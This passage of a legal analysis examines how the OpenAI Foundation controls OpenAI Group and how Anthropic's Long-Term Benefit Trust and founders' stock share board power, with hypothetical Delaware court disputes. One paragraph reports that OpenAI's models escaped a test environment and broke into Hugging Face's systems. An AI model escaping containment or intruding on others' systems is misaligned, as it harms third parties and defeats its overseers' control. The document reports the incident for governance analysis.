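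If five of the eight non-employee directors voted to dismiss Altman, he could therefore bring a section 225 case and would probably keep his post. But if a simple majority of Group's board can amend the bylaws, five of the nine directors could repeal the two-thirds rule and then vote again to dismiss him. Bishop Gassis's protection as chairman of his charity had the same weakness. A careful drafter would have required a two-thirds vote for the repeal as well, but the published accounts don't show whether OpenAI's lawyers did.

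### How the Foundation could get round the rule

Like Anthropic's trust, the Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can change who votes.

The Foundation could break a deadlock on Group's board over dismissing Altman, which requires the votes of two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors. Suppose four of the eight want to dismiss him and the other four refuse, so the vote falls two short. All eight also sit on the Foundation's board, along with Altman, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If Kolter and Christiano side with the four who favor dismissal, they have six of the Foundation's 11 votes, a majority even if everyone attends. The Foundation could then remove two of the opponents from Group's board, leaving six non-employee directors, and four votes would be exactly two-thirds.

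The two directors who have no vote at Group could decide who runs it. If the Foundation's board decides such matters by simple majority, its right to remove directors is more valuable than the two-thirds rule suggests. The removals would not trigger California's 21-day notice, because removing directors is not one of the four events that require it. Delaware's requirement is broader, covering "significant changes in corporate governance", and Jennings might argue that it applies.

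The practical obstacles are larger than the legal ones. Four directors would have to remove two colleagues and then keep serving with them on the Foundation's board. Staff and investors could also threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, when Altman's opponents had enough votes to remove him but could not keep him out.

### The critics' case and the replies

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed OpenAI's original plan to remove the charity's control. It argued that the plan threatened the charity's purpose, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and building it is only a means to that end. After OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control, the coalition wrote again in May 2025 to argue that control of the board was not enough.

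It mainly argued that directors' duties do not depend on who appointed them. A PBC director chosen by the charity would have to balance the mission against profit, just like one chosen by investors. If the charity replaced a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The attorneys general could not prevent this either, because they could supervise only what the charity had power to do.

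The letter asked for a clause in Group's charter that put the mission above everything else. It also asked for either the power to dismiss Group's directors and executives or another way to enforce that duty. The final terms meet these requests in part. The mission comes first only on safety and security, and the Foundation can dismiss directors but not executives. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission. It objected that the safety rule leaves out other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

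Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In a May 2025 letter to Bonta about a separate petition from nonprofits, OpenAI (2025) said that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to. It has defended the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Jennings emphasised that OpenAI had accepted the "primacy" of safety and security. Both attorneys general promised to keep watching the company.

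The critics were right about directors' duties at an ordinary PBC, and the safety clause resolves that objection only for the decisions it covers. Their objection to the shared directors is harder to answer. Someone who sits on both boards has to put the mission first when deciding whether to replace a Group director, then balance it against profit at Group's next meeting. OpenAI promised annual training on these separate duties, which may help a director who wants to keep them apart, but it gives no one else a reason to object when the directors agree.

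### The first year

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee has used its powers. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony somewhat weakens Weissman's claim, but it does not show what would happen if Group refused a request.

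In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety clause as a result. The incident alone does not prove a breach, because the clause controls what directors may consider and does not guarantee a safe outcome. Proving a breach would require evidence that directors weighed stockholders' returns when deciding how to test or supervise the models. The coalition did not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier warning signs.

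California's attorney general announced an investigation of the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. That is the closest either office is known to have come to enforcing the 2025 terms, but the announcement does not establish that OpenAI broke them.

In September 2026, OpenAI met one deadline by appointing Christiano to the Foundation's board but not to Group's. Delaware required two Foundation directors who do not serve on Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California's memorandum called for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone already on it in October 2025, before Christiano joined. Only the attorney general could raise this issue, and a court would be unlikely to order a remedy because the Foundation now has the second separate director that the clause was meant to produce.

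As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to Group's charter since the restructuring and no event that required 21 days' notice. A stock market listing, which Dina reported as possible in 2027, could change that. Group would generally need the Foundation's written approval to create new stock with a vote on directors, and an amendment that materially weakened the Class N stock would require notice to the attorney general. A listing would also lower the stake that investors need to sue over the mission, as Anthropic's listing did.

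## Anthropic's trust and the directors it elects

Two attorneys general can question how the OpenAI Foundation uses its power over OpenAI Group, but an attorney general's authority over charities probably doesn't extend to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), because its designers relied on a Delaware statute for trusts with noncharitable purposes. The trust's power depends on a single share of Anthropic's stock and the rights the company's charter gives its holder.

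### How the trust fills a board seat

The charter gives the trust's Class T share the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees choose each candidate among themselves, and the trust then votes its share for that person. These Class T directors have the same balancing duty as the other directors. The trustees can advise the board, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

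If the trustees thought the board was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order a delay, but they could replace some or all of the four directors whom only the trust can remove without cause. A trust with the only share in its class could probably do this by signing a written consent, unless the charter restricts such consents.

Enlarging the board should not dilute this power. Anthropic told investors that the Class T directors hold a majority of the authorised seats. On a board of nine, they would hold five.

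*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust has one share because Anthropic did a one-for-1,000 reverse split of Class T stock in September 2026. The share has no expiry date and no economic rights. The trustees are also meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, so that they don't gain from a profitable release or lose from a delay.

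The trust has five seats, which sitting trustees fill by majority vote. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees can renew their one-year terms indefinitely and must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before filling a seat. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The notice lets her object to a candidate but does not give her a veto.

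Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026 and one vacancy. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, who was also one of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

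Delaware law governs the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that it also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow powers keep the trust under that state's courts and law. This trustee does not help choose directors.

### From one seat to four

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces the trust to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. The founders used the time before then to test the legal structure, and they replaced the committee with a trust.

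In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors. It was to elect two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised it a board majority within four years. The company also created a seat for its newer investors to fill. Anthropic chose to phase in the trust's power partly so it could correct mistakes, and partly because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

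Zinner notes that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026 under Anthropic's pre-listing charter. Directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority of the board until April, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers of those shares vote on the three other directors but not on the four that the trust elects.

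### The founders' share

The listing also introduced Class F stock, the single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds it. The share's number of votes adjusts to keep that percentage. If the Class A shares had 1,000 votes in total, the founders' share would have about 1,004, and if Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes would double too.

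A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore choose three directors. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, which leaves the decision to ordinary investors. Anthropic justified the arrangement to investors by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

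The share's power starts to run out once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which follows the final prospectus, the company buys the share back for nothing after a further 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors and the trust would keep its four. The Standard reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows removal only for cause, which could affect the trust as well as investors. Unless Anthropic's charter preserved the trust's power to remove its own directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director they had lost confidence in.

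### Rights in the charter and in the trust agreement

Anthropic made the main documents public when it filed for the listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of the October filing, and the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. These documents take precedence over older descriptions of the trust, including the designers' 2023 account, though that account still helps explain how the parts fit together.

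| Right or duty | Document | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust elects and removes four directors | Charter | The trust, any other stockholder, or a person who claims the seat |
| The trust receives notice of major company actions | Charter, in the 2023 design | The trust |
| Trustees receive company information | Contract with Anthropic, in the 2023 design | The trustees |
| Trustees act for the trust's purpose | Trust agreement | Anthropic and qualifying groups of stockholders, in the 2023 design |
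| Founders decide how to vote the Class F share | Founder agreement | Probably the founders themselves |

The 2023 contract let the trustees request any information they reasonably needed for the trust's purpose. The company could refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid clearly excessive cost. A request for the results of a safety test would be hard to refuse on either ground. As with OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, the trustees could ask a court to enforce the contract, but a breach would not change who sits on the board.

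*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written when little about the trust was public, questioned why Morley and colleagues named the company and stockholders as enforcers instead of the trustees. They probably did so because enforcing a trust means holding its trustees to their duties. The trustees don't need that power to elect a director, because they vote the Class T share themselves and can sue under section 225 if the company disregards the vote.

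The arrangement is weaker if the trustees neglect their job. If they left two of their four seats empty for a year, three of the five sitting directors would be ones chosen by the general vote, which the founders control. Someone could accuse the trustees of breaching their duty to use their powers for the mission. But the enforcers named in 2023 were the company and its large, long-term stockholders, who might prefer the seats empty.

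Anthropic is not well placed to sue the trustees either. Its board would normally have to authorise the lawsuit, and the trustees could unseat most of its members. The co-founders are more plausible enforcers. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total, but whether they qualify to sue depends on the minimum stake and holding period in the trust agreement.

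### How the trust can end

Dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the stockholders with voting rights, according to NPR, so any one co-founder could block it.

The second condition is less clear. If the Class F share counted towards the majority, seven founders who agreed would already have 50.1% of the votes, and the condition would add nothing. It would be a real check only if it measured other people's votes. Anthropic has also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries a vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that employees' votes count on this question.

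Class N stock, which Amazon and Google hold, generally has no vote. Zinner puts their stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4%. Together they could therefore own 28% of Anthropic and still have no vote on whether the trust continues, unless the law required a vote of their class.

Investors had more influence under an earlier charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a clause that offered two routes for a stockholder vote without the trust's shares. One required 85% of the voting power. The other required support from the founders' voting stock, half of the first investors' preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. According to NPR, investors can no longer end the trust if even one founder objects.

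Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation statute gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, even if the charter gives it no vote. The trust holds all the Class T stock, so it could veto an ordinary amendment that took away its four seats. A charter can probably avoid this veto by making the stock's special rights end automatically after a specified stockholder vote, because the stockholders would then be using a condition already built into the stock rather than amending its terms.

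The blog post describes a similar difficulty in the earlier charter. On one reading, Class T stock lasted forever unless the trust chose to convert it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* acknowledged that this reading was hard to reconcile with the stockholders' power to override the trust. A judge would read the two provisions together and try to give each some effect.

### Whether the founders could overrule the trustees

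In 2023 the main worry was investors' power over the trust. The post that suggested the trust might be powerless focused on a clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without its consent. The post could not specify the size of that majority or who held the votes.

Anthropic had explained the clause by calling the trust an experiment and saying that it is rare to get something like this right at the first attempt. It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get round it, but also wanted a way to correct a bad design. The majority required for changes was therefore to rise as the trust gained power, since the company would know more by then and have less need to make them. Its 2026 filing similarly said that planning for the disappearance of the Class T stock was meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

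Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, described the danger of having no such escape when he told Fortune that the people guarding the social mission at a Unilever business could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and have no money at risk, so investors have some reason to want protection from them.

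The current terms give that protection mainly to the founders. Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard Law School, warned in NPR's report that during a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Employees would have a strong financial motive to do so. NPR estimates their combined equity at $232 billion. At the offer price, that is about 2.8 billion shares, more than twice as many as Anthropic sold to the public. Some of that equity may not carry votes yet, but its value still depends on the share price.

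OpenAI's crisis makes the warning more credible. Its employees had no vote in November 2023 but reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's employees can help dissolve the trust, they would have a legal mechanism for achieving the same result. Rijo reports that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, so someone who left for a rival over safety concerns would lose their vote.

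However, all seven founders would have to agree, so any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees. They left OpenAI to start a company with a stronger commitment to safety, so it is far from certain that they would all oppose the trust. But this check depends on people who work closely together and who, according to NPR, each own more than $20 billion of Anthropic stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces but does not remove their financial motive.

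TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that in November 2023 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors that the company could not have a crisis like OpenAI's. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that it could (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

Israel had the better argument when the trust elected one director out of five, but Hadfield has the better one now that the four Class T directors are a majority of the board. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require more votes, those directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Amodei and the other founders could respond by trying to end the trust, an option Sam Altman did not have.

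Mowshowitz adds that the trust resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. The current trustees' careers support this, since none of the four, unlike Christiano, is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have several backgrounds, including expertise in AI safety. An appointment that didn't fit this intention would still be valid unless the trust agreement required the expertise.

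### If the company refuses to seat a director

Suppose one of the trust's four seats falls vacant while the board is split over releasing a new model. The trust elects a researcher who wants to wait. Anthropic's officers say the election is invalid and leave her off the list of directors.

This would immediately end the trust's majority. Of the other six directors, three would be chosen by the trust and three by the general vote. A proposal to delay the release would fail on a tie. Either group could normally also prevent a quorum by staying away.

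The trust, the researcher or any other stockholder could sue in the Court of Chancery under section 225, without the larger stake that section 367 requires for suits over the mission. They could ask for a status quo order to stop the release until the judge ruled.

The charter would override any bylaw or board resolution that gave the officers a veto over the trust's choice, so the company's best defence would be a condition in the charter itself. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that seat was vacant and the approval was missing, the researcher would probably lose. For any of the other three seats, an objection to her views on AI would be irrelevant.

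A defect inside the trust would be harder to assess. The company might show that only two of the four trustees had agreed to elect her, when the trust agreement required three. The judge could consider this because section 227 covers disputes over who has the right to vote particular shares. If the trustees lacked authority to vote the share, the election would fail, though they could probably hold a proper vote the next day. A smaller lapse, such as a failure to consult someone, might breach the trust agreement without affecting the election. No court has decided how far such a lapse would matter to a company that is not a trustee.

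### If stockholders vote to end the trust during a safety dispute

In this example, all four Class T directors are in place, and they outvote the other three to delay a model's release for six months of testing. The share price falls. All seven founders then vote to dissolve the trust, and Anthropic announces that a majority of voting stockholders has agreed.

The trust would be the natural plaintiff, again in the Court of Chancery, this time under section 225(b), which covers votes other than elections. The company might object that the trust stopped being a stockholder when its share lost its rights. That objection depends on the vote being valid, which is the point in dispute, so a judge would be unlikely to dismiss the case on that ground. The four directors could also sue under section 225(a) to confirm that they still held their seats.

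The charter would control again, together with any matching terms in the trust agreement. The judge would have to determine whose votes made up the majority. If the company had counted the Class F share and the charter excluded it, the vote might fail. If employees' stock counted, the judge might have to decide whether particular employees still held it. The trust could also argue under section 242(b)(2) that nobody could take away its rights without its consent. The company would answer that the share had always been subject to this vote.

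The judge would not decide whether the model was safe. The trust could argue that the founders had acted for money, but stockholders may generally vote in their own interest. The founders would also be using a power that Anthropic had disclosed before anyone bought its listed shares. The trust would have a stronger case under the fairness test if the company had misled the people voting, for example by hiding a test result that explained the delay.

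The practical outcome could depend on timing, because Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting. During those ten days the four directors would still be a majority and could withhold the model, disclose more about the risk, or even dismiss the chief executive. If the charter let stockholders act by written consent, the founders might move faster.

Even a valid vote might not remove the four directors immediately, because directors normally stay on after their terms end. Unless the charter removed them along with the trust, the four could keep voting until stockholders replaced them. The Class F share's 50.1% would then probably let the founders choose the whole board.

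### If two people claim the same trusteeship

Trustees' terms last only a year, so a dispute over one of the five seats could easily arise. Suppose a trustee's term is about to end, and she and two colleagues vote to renew it, making three votes out of five. The other two trustees say that she cannot vote on her own seat, so the renewal failed and the seat is vacant. When her term ends, they appoint someone else, with the support of one of the colleagues who had voted to renew it.

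Section 225 does not cover this dispute directly, because a trustee is not a director or officer of Anthropic. Either claimant would have to ask the Court of Chancery to use its general authority over trusts. The court would apply the trust agreement, interpreted under Delaware trust law. Anthropic's charter determines the powers attached to the Class T share but not who the trustees are, unless the charter adopts the trust agreement's rules on that point.

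It is uncertain whether the claimants have standing, because neither is necessarily one of the enforcers named in the 2023 account. A court would probably still hear someone who says she holds the office, since she is defending her own position and not supervising how others run the trust. If the court refused, an enforcer would have to bring the case, and it might have a reason to prefer one claimant. The company could bring it, for example, but its founders would not be neutral if they expected one claimant to favour faster releases.

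The agreement might also fail to specify whether a trustee can vote on her own renewal, whether she stays in office after her term until she is replaced, and whether a majority means three of the five seats or a majority of the trustees serving. With four trustees serving, as there were at the time of the listing, both definitions require three votes. With three serving, the first would require all three votes and the second only two.

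The dispute over the fifth trustee could reach a section 225 case indirectly if the trustees elected a director before it was resolved. If the other four trustees split two to two and the contested vote decided the election, the judge would have to decide whose vote counted to determine who held the board seat. In the Virginia family dispute, the court similarly had to decide which relatives were members before it could identify the board. But if three undisputed trustees had voted for the new director, the contested vote would not change the result, and the judge could confirm the director without deciding who the fifth trustee was.
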